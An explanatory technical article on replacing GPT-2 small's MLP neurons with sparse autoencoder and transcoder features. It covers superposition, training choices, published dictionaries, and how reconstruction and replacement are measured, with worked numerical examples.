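# Sparse autoencoder and transcoder features as substitutes for GPT-2 small's MLP neurons

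## GPT-2 small's MLP neurons and the search for a substitute

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It has roughly 120 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its weights are public and it runs on a laptop, which has helped make it a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute.

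An explanation of that kind has to describe the model in terms of smaller parts. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to provide alternative units known as features. How well these features can substitute for neurons is still an open question.

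### One layer, neuron by neuron

GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each of the model's 12 layers reads this vector and adds to it twice, first through its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and then through its MLP, which processes each position on its own.

Write x for the residual stream vector as the MLP layer receives it, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The layer's output is

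MLP(x) = c + Σⱼ GELU(uⱼ · x + bⱼ) vⱼ, with j running from 1 to 3,072.

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its input vector uⱼ holds 768 weights, and the dot product uⱼ · x measures how far x points in that direction. The bias bⱼ shifts the result, and the GELU function turns it into the neuron's activation. The activation scales the output vector vⱼ, which also holds 768 weights, and the layer adds the scaled vector to the residual stream. The constant vector c is the same for every token. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. At 1,536 weights each, they account for a little under half of the model's parameters.

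GELU(z) is z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An input of 3 gives about 2.996 and an input of −3 gives about −0.004, so the function leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Between these extremes it reaches a minimum of about −0.17. A neuron's activation is therefore almost never exactly zero. For each token, the layer's output is a sum of 3,072 vectors, many scaled by small amounts, and a full account of that output would have to include all of them.

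Given the formula, one can study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it or by inspecting its weights to see what it detects and what it does downstream, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. The formula also gives a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. The axes of the residual stream are more or less arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's predictions. Rotating the hidden units of an MLP layer would change the result, because GELU acts on each one separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Its individual axes are more likely to be meaningful, but this is not guaranteed.

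### Readable neurons and mixed ones

Some of GPT-2 small's neurons have a recognisable meaning. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron whose activation depends on whether the surrounding text is in Commonwealth or American English.

It is harder to establish how common such neurons are. The 2024 study of universal neurons addressed this indirectly, by testing which neurons recur when the same architecture is retrained. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through five replications of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, averaged those correlations, and subtracted the figure they got after randomly rotating the neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, which 4.16%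 of neurons in the GPT-2 small replication met, against 1.23% in GPT-2 medium. The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. They were also mostly inactive, with occasional strong activations, as one would expect of a detector for a single thing. The rest tended to have inputs distributed like a bell curve.

Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most of what the network does. That conclusion may be too strong, because a neuron with no counterpart in another training run could still be readable. The 4.16% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons are readable.

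A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is usually called polysemantic. In a much-cited example from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer language model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The neuron adds a multiple of the same vector vⱼ to the residual stream whichever of the four activates it. An observer who knows only that the neuron fired can't tell which of the four was present, so an explanation that runs through this neuron has to include other neurons to identify the input.

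Published figures for "GPT-2 neurons" do not always refer to GPT-2 small. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of neurons, and OpenAI announced the results as covering GPT-2. The release's documentation, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, identifies the model as GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, which has 307,200 neurons, more than eight times as many as GPT-2 small. According to the same documentation, OpenAI added descriptions for GPT-2 small on 5 July 2023, but used a slightly different method, so the two sets are not directly comparable. That August OpenAI reported that its code had used a variant of GELU, which put GPT-2 small's activations off by a median of 0.009.

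### Superposition

Most of the field adopted superposition as the explanation for why a network mixes unrelated things in one neuron. In this explanation, the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept pushes the pair of activations in a different direction. For example, concept A could push them towards (1, 0), B towards (−0.5, 0.87) and C towards (−0.5, −0.87), with the three directions 120 degrees apart. (This example is simplified, because real GELU activations cannot go this far below zero.) The dot product of the activations with a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, and a cut-off at zero removes the false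 readings. When A and B occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read as 0.5, half their true strength. This error, called interference, arises because three concepts share two neurons. It matters little if A and B rarely occur together, which is why the hypothesis requires concepts to be sparse, each absent from nearly all tokens.

In this sketch, the first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, but measuring along the three directions would separate the concepts cleanly. A space of 3,072 neurons has room for far more than 3,072 almost perpendicular directions, so the possible gain is much larger than the sketch's three concepts from two neurons.

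Some evidence for this pattern comes from real models. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 properties of text from a small number of neurons, in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that each fired for many unrelated phrases, and they showed how a model represents a compound such as "social security" through a combination of these neurons. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property, such as whether the text is Python code, but they warned that existing methods could not prove that a neuron had only one meaning.

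If superposition is right, the sensible move is to stop reading neurons one at a time and look for the directions. Writing h for the vector of a layer's 3,072 activations, the aim is a decomposition

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

with more directions dᵢ than there are neurons, and with almost all the strengths fᵢ(h) equal to zero on any given token. The full set of directions is a dictionary, and each direction together with its rule for switching on is a feature.

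A mixed neuron does not prove superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues, who favour the superposition hypothesis, illustrate this with a model that has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. There are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

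In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples and that most neurons in modern models are readable. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that a neuron starts with one idea and comes to detect related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which seems unrelated to "iy" without the middle step. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

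Dictionaries may still be useful, but if many neurons are already readable, a dictionary must improve on them enough to justify adding a second trained network with its own errors. Readability alone would almost always be enough if the neurons were impossible to interpret.

### What a substitute has to do

The two main kinds of substitute are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce a set of activations from a few active features. When it is trained on an MLP layer's activations, the original neurons still do the computation, and the autoencoder re-describes the result. A transcoder takes the layer's input and produces the layer's output, so it replaces the neurons entirely. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, among other models.

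One requirement for either is that a person can understand its units. One of the GPT-2 small transcoder features that Dunefsky and colleagues examined, in the first MLP layer, gets its strongest direct input from tokens such as "kowski", "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", and seems to detect Polish and similar surnames. But features, like neurons, can also look like mixtures. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, includes one from an OpenAI sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's layer-6 MLP activations. GPT-4 Turbo described it as "URLs ending in '.html'", while a user's description also includes "stories", "ism", "index" and "infographic".

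Another demand is that the model should predict text about as well with the substitute in place as it did before. Dunefsky and colleagues test this by swapping in the transcoder and measuring the change in the model's average prediction loss. Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a good decomposition cover these two demands: people should be able to interpret when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and the features together should account for a significant part of the layer's effect on the loss.

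Those criteria do not test whether the substitute uses the same mechanism as the original layer to reach its output. The 2024 study of universal neurons makes this distinction when comparing networks. Two networks can have the same input-output behaviour but use different computational steps, just as two programs can sort a list with different algorithms.

A toy layer shows how a substitute can meet one of these demands without meeting another. The layer receives two numbers, F for how French a text looks and R for how much it resembles a recipe, and should output 1 if at least one is present. It uses max(0, z) instead of GELU to keep the arithmetic simple. The original layer has two neurons, max(0, F + R) and max(0, F + R − 1), and subtracts the second from the first. A substitute has three features, max(0, F − R), max(0, R − F) and max(0, F + R − 1), and adds them.

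| Text | F | R | Original layer | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French, not a recipe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe, not French | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint signs of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The substitute matches the original exactly on the four ordinary kinds of text, and it is easier to interpret. At most one feature is active at a time, and each has a plain description: French but not a recipe, recipe but not French, or French recipe. The original's first neuron fires for both French and recipes. The original adds up evidence and subtracts the excess, while the substitute sorts texts into separate categories, so their outputs differ in the last row. An evaluation that used only ordinary texts would miss this difference.

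Without its third feature, the substitute in the toy example is just as readable but outputs 0 for French recipes, so it fails on behaviour. An exact copy of the original layer passes on behaviour and mechanism but is no easier to read than the original.

Matching the layer's mechanism is the hardest of these requirements for real dictionaries to meet. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's activations does little to help. Dunefsky and colleagues note that its features tend to be combinations of many neurons, so tracing how a feature before the layer influences one after it can mean following an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder removes that obstacle by replacing the neurons with its own features, but it is trained to match the layer's output with few active features, whether or not it computes that output by the same steps.

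## Training a sparse dictionary on an MLP layer

Anyone who trains a dictionary has to decide where in the layer it goes, how to keep most of its features inactive at any one time, how many features it has and what text to train it on. These decisions affect what the features can explain. Researchers have made them differently, so published dictionaries are hard to compare.

### Where to attach it

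As before, x is the layer's normalised input and h is the vector of its 3,072 neuron activations. The layer's output is y = MLP(x). A dictionary can reconstruct h, reconstruct y, or replace the whole computation from x to y.

An SAE on h breaks the neuron activations into features, each a direction in the space of 3,072 neurons. The output weights are linear, so multiplying a feature's direction by them gives the vector that the feature contributes to the residual stream. The SAE therefore covers the second half of the layer, from h to y, and leaves the first half, from x to h, unchanged.

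Training an SAE on h also wastes some effort. The output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so h can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing y. No other part of the model uses h, so these changes don't affect the model's output, but the training loss penalizes errors in those directions as heavily as errors that change y. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on neuron activations in this way.

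An SAE on y avoids this, because everything in y reaches the residual stream. Its features are vectors that the layer writes, so their effects on later layers are easier to follow. But the SAE leaves the layer's entire computation of y unexplained, and its features have no direct connection to individual neurons. If a feature for legal language is active, we know that the layer wrote something about legal language, but not which inputs caused it.

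A transcoder approximates the MLP layer's whole computation, from its input x to its output y. Each feature detects a direction in x and writes a vector to y. The layer normalisation before the MLP remains, as does the reconstruction error, which is the part of y that the transcoder fails to produce.

The term "MLP SAE" can therefore mean several things, even within one paper. Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP outputs to compare their accuracy with that of transcoders, so that both kinds of dictionary replaced the same vector. For the interpretability comparison, in a layer of the larger model Pythia-410M, they trained the SAE on the MLP's input, because a feature's encoder alone determines when it fires and they wanted both encoders to take the same vectors as input.

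### Encoder, decoder and loss

In its basic form, an SAE on neuron activations computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises, on average over many tokens,

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Each row of W_enc is one feature's encoder vector, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's decoder vector. The vector z holds the feature activations, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. For an SAE on the MLP output, y replaces h throughout.

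A transcoder has almost the same equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A sparse autoencoder and a transcoder differ only in their input and training target. A transcoder is an MLP layer with ReLU instead of GELU, and each of its features has an input vector, a bias and an output vector, as a neuron does. It has many more units than the original layer and is trained to keep most of them inactive.

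An SAE needs that pressure toward sparsity because it could otherwise copy h easily. With 6,144 features, it could reproduce h perfectly by giving each neuron one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values, but those features would be no more informative than the neurons.

Finding the sparsest combination of decoder vectors that reproduces h is a hard search problem. An SAE encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues preferred this simpler method partly because it handles very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE encoder has about the same computing power as an MLP layer, so a later layer could plausibly extract the same features from h.

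They also gave every decoder vector a length of 1. Without a limit like this, training could halve all the activations and double all the decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the L1 penalty in half.

### A forward pass by hand

This example uses a layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs. For simplicity, it has ReLU instead of GELU and no biases. Neuron 1 has input weights (0.6, 0) and output weights (1, 0). Neuron 2 has input weights (0.8, −1) and output weights (0.5, 1).

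For the input x = (2, 0), neuron 1 has an activation of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. So h = (1.2, 1.6), and the layer's output is

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.5, 1) = (2, 1.6).

Now attach an SAE with three features to h:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Encoder bias | Decoder vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

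The encoder gives

A: 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0

B: −2.4 + 1.6 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0

C: 1.2 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.8.

Only C is active, and the reconstruction is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44). It differs from h by 0.12 and 0.16, for a squared error of 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04. With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the total loss is 0.76. If the reconstruction replaces h in the model, the output weights map it to (1.8, 1.44), 10% short of the true output.

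Both neurons were active, but the SAE needed only one feature because feature C represents the two neurons firing together in a ratio of 3 to 4. Only feature A is active when neuron 1 fires alone with an activation of 1, and only feature B is active when neuron 2 fires alone with that activation.

A transcoder for the same layer starts from x. This one has two features and no decoder bias:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Encoder bias | Decoder vector |
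| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.8) |
| Q | (0.5, 1) | −1 | (−0.5, −1) |

For x = (2, 0), P's activation is 2 and Q's is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The output is 2 × (1, 0.8) = (2, 1.6), exactly what the layer produces.

For x = (2, 1), neuron 1 in the original layer stays at 1.2 but neuron 2 drops to 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so the layer's output is (1.5, 0.6). In the transcoder, P is at 2 and Q is at 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which gives (2, 1.6) + (−0.5, −1) = (1.5, 0.6). The transcoder again matches the layer's output exactly, although neither P nor Q corresponds to a single neuron. P writes what both neurons would write together, and Q subtracts some of it when the second input is present.

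The outputs don't match at x = (1, 1). Neuron 1 is at 0.6 and neuron 2 is off, since 0.8 − 1 is negative, so the layer's output is (0.6, 0). P is at 1 and Q is at 0.5, so the dictionary's output is (0.75, 0.3). The squared error is 0.15² + 0.3² = 0.1125. Training would adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the average loss. If such inputs are rare, the adjustment for this error will be small, because a large one could increase the error on common inputs.

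### Keeping most features off

The L1 penalty is a workable substitute for penalizing L0, the number of active features. A small change to a weight almost never changes L0, so its gradient is almost always zero and can't be used for training. The L1 penalty falls smoothly as a feature's activation shrinks, so gradient descent can reduce it.

The penalty also weakens features that should be active. In the SAE above, C could have reproduced h perfectly with an activation of 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error would then be zero and the penalty 0.8, for a total loss of 0.8. An activation of 1.8 reproduces h less accurately but has a loss of 0.76, so training lowers the activation to 1.8.

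Suppose only one feature is active, its decoder vector has length 1 and its correct activation is s. The loss for an activation of a is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2. The penalty term λa therefore lowers strong and weak activations by the same amount, λ/2, and a feature whose correct activation is below λ/2 stays off.

The constant λ is also awkward to set, because the resulting L0 depends on the data and the type of dictionary. Dunefsky and colleagues needed a transcoder and an SAE with similar sparsity for their Pythia-410M comparison. The transcoder had an L0 of 44.04 with λ = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The SAE had more active features, with an L0 of 47.85, despite its stronger penalty of λ = 7.0 × 10⁻⁵.

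Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the L1 penalty. Their encoder uses a function called TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre)).

Here h is whatever vector the SAE reconstructs, and b_pre is a learned bias that the decoder adds back. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. The loss is only the squared error, so it has no term that pulls the surviving activations towards zero. In the example, TopK with k = 1 would select C, and training could then raise C's bias from −1 to −0.8, which would raise its activation to 2.

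Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small's residual stream, TopK autoencoders damaged the model's predictions less than ReLU autoencoders with the same width and L0. They did not run this comparison on an MLP layer. One drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of features for every token, whether the token is a comma or a rare chemical name.

JumpReLU lets the number vary. Each feature has its own learned threshold θ, and its activation is

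JumpReLU(a) = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise.

With an ordinary ReLU, C's bias of −1 keeps C off when only one neuron is active at 1, but it also subtracts 1 from C's activation whenever C is on. With JumpReLU, C could have the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), no bias and a threshold of 1. Then h = (1.2, 1.6) gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, the correct activation. A single neuron at 1 gives 0.6 or 0.8, which is below the threshold, so C stays off.

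JumpReLU's threshold is harder to train than a bias. Moving it slightly has no effect unless some value is right at the threshold, so training has to use an approximate gradient. JumpReLU also needs a sparsity penalty, since nothing else stops the thresholds from settling too low. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which studies GPT-2 small, uses plain ReLU for simplicity.

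### Width and dead features

Researchers often give a dictionary's width as a multiple of either the MLP's input dimension or its number of neurons, and the two can give different multiples for the same dictionary. Dunefsky and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 small have 32 times as many features as the MLP input has dimensions, which makes 24,576 features, or 8 per neuron. Bricken and colleagues used the number of neurons, and trained SAEs with between 1 and 256 features for each of their MLP's 512 neurons. They did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 features, which is also 8 per neuron.

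A transcoder of this width has about 37.7 million weights in its encoder and decoder, compared with 4.7 million in the MLP layer it replaces. Twelve of them, one per layer, have about 450 million, nearly four times as many as all of GPT-2 small. Any gain in simplicity must come from few features being active on each token and from each feature being easier to understand than a neuron.

More features generally allow a lower reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues caution against giving that too much weight. An infinitely wide dictionary could assign a separate feature to every possible vector and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, without finding any structure. A wider dictionary's lower error can come partly from this sort of memorising.

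Wider dictionaries also need more training. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the width. By that rule, going from 32,768 to 131,072 features takes about 2.3 times as many tokens.

Some features may never activate. If a feature is inactive for a token, the reconstruction does not depend on its weights, so that token has no effect on them in training. A feature that is inactive for every token therefore stops learning. Gao and colleagues called a feature dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of a dictionary could be dead without countermeasures.

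Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features. They periodically looked for features that had stopped firing and reset their encoder weights to match examples that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each feature's encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, so that the feature would respond to the direction it writes. They also added a second loss term that trains the most promising dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both measures, only 7% of the features were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

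Dunefsky and colleagues did not use resampling for the SAEs and transcoders they compared. A dictionary's stated width is best read as an upper limit on its number of working features.

### Training text

The amount of training text varies even more than the widths. Dunefsky and colleagues used 60 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Bricken and colleagues used activations from 8 billion tokens of the Pile, a more varied collection, and found that more data made features look sharper and easier to interpret.

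The difference in training tokens matters most for rare features. Something that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears about 600 times in 60 million tokens and 80,000 times in 8 billion. With 24,576 features to fit, some of the rarer ones in the smaller run may have had too few examples to be learned well. But the smaller run is short enough to make trying many settings practical. Each GPT-2 small dictionary in Dunefsky and colleagues' comparison took about 30 minutes to train on one A100 graphics processor.

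The researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders only and reused it for the SAEs, because they lacked the computing power for a separate search. They acknowledge that this could have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. This is a reason for caution about small differences between the two, in either direction.

Passage length could also matter. GPT-2 small can process up to 1,024 tokens at once, but Dunefsky and colleagues trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, and Gao and colleagues on passages of 64. A feature that depends on something several hundred tokens earlier, such as the topic of a long document, can't show its usual behaviour in passages that short. Because the test passages were as short as the training passages, the published results don't measure how well the dictionaries work on longer text.

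### Skip connections and cross-layer transcoders

A few active features may be a poor way to express some of what an MLP layer does. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder. W_skip is a matrix that applies to every token, regardless of which features are active. In GPT-2 small it would be 768 by 768, or about 590,000 weights, far fewer than the dictionary has.

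The skip connection is meant to help the transcoder match how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. As long as the same 32 features stay active, an ordinary transcoder's output can move in at most 32 directions, one for each decoder vector. The original layer's output can move in many more because thousands of its neurons are at least slightly active. Near zero, GELU is close to a straight line with a slope of one half, so the small contributions of many neurons can add up to something roughly linear in x. Without a skip connection, a transcoder would have to approximate that sum using only the few active features.

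Paulo and colleagues set W₂ and W_skip to zero at the start of training and b₂ to the layer's average output, so the skip transcoder initially outputs that average for every token. They trained it with k equal to 32, 64 or 128 on several models of up to about 2 billion parameters, using 8 billion tokens for each. The models did not include GPT-2 small, but they did include Pythia-160M, which is close to it in size. In Pythia-160M, the skip connection reduced the damage to the model's predictions without making the features harder to interpret.

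That result concerns only the features, but the skip connection is also part of the substitute. It produces part of the layer's output in a form that no one has labelled, and Paulo and colleagues left a deeper analysis of it to future work. They expect it to do little harm when researchers trace connections between features, because a linear path is easy to follow. Still, anyone who uses a skip transcoder to explain a layer has to say what W_skip contributes or leave that share of the output unexplained.

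A cross-layer transcoder changes the arrangement in a different way. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used one to stand in for the MLP layers of an 18-layer model. A feature takes its input at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for the output of every later MLP layer. If z⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the activations of the features that read from layer i, the estimate for layer l is

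ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σᵢ W_dec⁽ⁱ→ˡ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾, with i running over layer l and all the layers before it.

A cross-layer transcoder can shorten an explanation. When several layers in a row write similar vectors in response to the same thing, it may need only one feature, while ordinary transcoders need one in each layer. But it is not a self-contained substitute for any single layer, because features from layer 2, for example, may supply part of layer 7's output. It is also much larger than the model it explains. Goodfire's version for GPT-2 small has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all. Counting the separate decoder vectors, it has about 3.4 billion weights, compared with roughly 120 million in GPT-2 small.

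### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small's MLP layers

The table lists the published dictionaries whose attachment point and width are documented. Every set except the cross-layer transcoder has a separate dictionary for each of the 12 layers.

| Dictionary | Attachment point | Features per layer | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues | Normalised MLP input to MLP output | 24,576 | L1 penalty, L0 not listed |
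| SAEs by OpenAI, December 2023 | Neuron activations | 32,768 | L1 penalty with λ = 0.01, L0 not listed |
| SAEs by OpenAI, December 2023 | MLP output | 32,768 | L1 penalty with λ = 0.01, L0 not listed |
| SAEs by OpenAI, June 2024 | Neuron activations | 32,768 | TopK, k not listed |
| SAEs by OpenAI, June 2024 | MLP output | 32,768 or 131,072 | TopK, k not listed |
| Cross-layer transcoder by Goodfire | Normalised MLP input to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | 49,152 | ReLU, L0 of 79 |

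Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders are on Hugging Face, in pchlenski's *gpt2-transcoders*. Each file name gives the layer, attachment point and width, and a companion file records how often each feature fires, which helps identify dead features. A separate folder, "lower_l0", holds sparser versions. A second set, with one folder per layer, is in jacobdunefsky's *gpt2small-transcoders*. Results attributed to "the GPT-2 small transcoders" could therefore come from different dictionaries.

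The settings for the 2023 SAEs come from the documentation of OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, which lists about 64 million tokens of training data. Neuronpedia also hosts the neuron-activation versions as *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, where users can browse the features without downloading anything.

The 2024 SAEs accompany a paper by Gao and colleagues, but its experiments on GPT-2 small use the residual stream at layer 8, so its results do not describe the MLP dictionaries in the table. The documentation of OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) lists five attachment points in each layer, of which only the neuron activations and the MLP output belong to the MLP. Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI* and *0-MLP_128K-OAI* show the two widths for the MLP output and list the training text as OpenWebText, in passages of 64 tokens. Copies of the weights are in jbloom's *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-32k-mlp-out-SAEs*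 and *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-mlp-out-SAEs*.

In November 2026, Neuronpedia added GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, so readers can now browse neurons and SAE features on the same site. Its list of releases for the model, *GPT2-Small*, included no transcoders that month. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has posted the files of a cross-layer transcoder with ReLU activations as *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp8*.

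Only Goodfire's entry in the table includes an L0, which could count the active features in one layer or in all 12 together. Comparing any of the others fairly requires running them on the same text and counting the active features. The penalty strength λ can't replace that count, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in h multiplies the squared error by four but the L1 penalty by only two, so the same λ would produce a less sparse dictionary.

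## Measuring how much of the layer's work survives the swap

One way to test a dictionary is to compare its output with the original layer's. Another is to run GPT-2 small with the dictionary in place and see how the predictions change. The two tests can give different results because the rest of the model depends on some parts of the layer's output more than on others.

### Comparing outputs

Suppose an MLP layer writes two numbers for each token, and a transcoder imitates it on a text of four tokens:

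| Token | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Active features | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 1) | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, −0.6) | 3 | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) | 2 | 0.20 |

L0 is the average number of active features, here 8 / 4 = 2. It means little without a measure of error, since a dictionary whose features never fire has an L0 of zero.

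The average squared error is 0.10, and whether that is large depends on the variance of the layer's output. That variance is 2, because each of the four outputs is a squared distance of 2 from their average, (1, 0). The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore 0.10 / 2 = 0.05. FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a substitute that gives the average output for every token. Some papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. Dividing by the average squared length of the output, which is 3 here, would give 0.033 for the same transcoder, so error percentages from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

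*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 for GPT-2, or an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5% with an L0 of 88. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had three times as many features but a higher error of 21.7%, with an L0 of 235.

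Two substitutes with the same FVU can do very different amounts of damage, because FVU counts equally large errors the same whatever their direction. If later layers in the example used only the second of the two output numbers, the error on token 1 would have no effect, while the error on token 2 would have its full effect.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for how closely the substitute's outputs match the original layer's, and "replacement" for how closely the altered model matches the original model. It notes that researchers came to prefer transcoders over MLP-output SAEs partly because transcoders disturb the model's predictions less at a similar FVU. Reconstruction takes little compute to measure and is easy to train on, but a substitute meant to explain the model's behaviour has to do well on replacement.

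### The rise in loss and its baseline

The usual replacement test puts the substitute into the model and measures the prediction loss. For one token, the loss in nats is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the swap lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92. When the average loss over a long text rises by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about 10%.

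A rise of 0.03 nats sounds small, but it could be most of what the layer contributes. Loss recovered puts the rise on a scale:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_substitute) / (L_ablated − L_intact).

It is 100% if the substitute does no damage and 0% if the substitute is no better than the ablated layer. The result depends heavily on how one ablates the layer. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with its average over a dataset, and zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Take these made-up losses:

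| Version of the layer | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Intact | 3.50 |
| Substitute | 3.53 |
| Mean ablation | 3.60 |
| Zero ablation | 4.00 |

The substitute recovers 70% of the loss increase caused by mean ablation (0.07 / 0.10) and 94% of the increase caused by zero ablation (0.47 / 0.50). The percentages differ even though the substitute is the same and leaves the loss 0.03 above the original model's in both cases.

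Zero ablation is often the harsher baseline because it also removes the part of the output that is the same for every token, which later layers may rely on. A dictionary can supply that part with its decoder bias alone. In the example, a dictionary with no working features and a decoder bias equal to the layer's average output would have a loss of 3.60, scoring 80% against zero ablation but 0% against mean ablation. Mean ablation is the better baseline for judging features because a dictionary can't raise its score just by supplying the average output.

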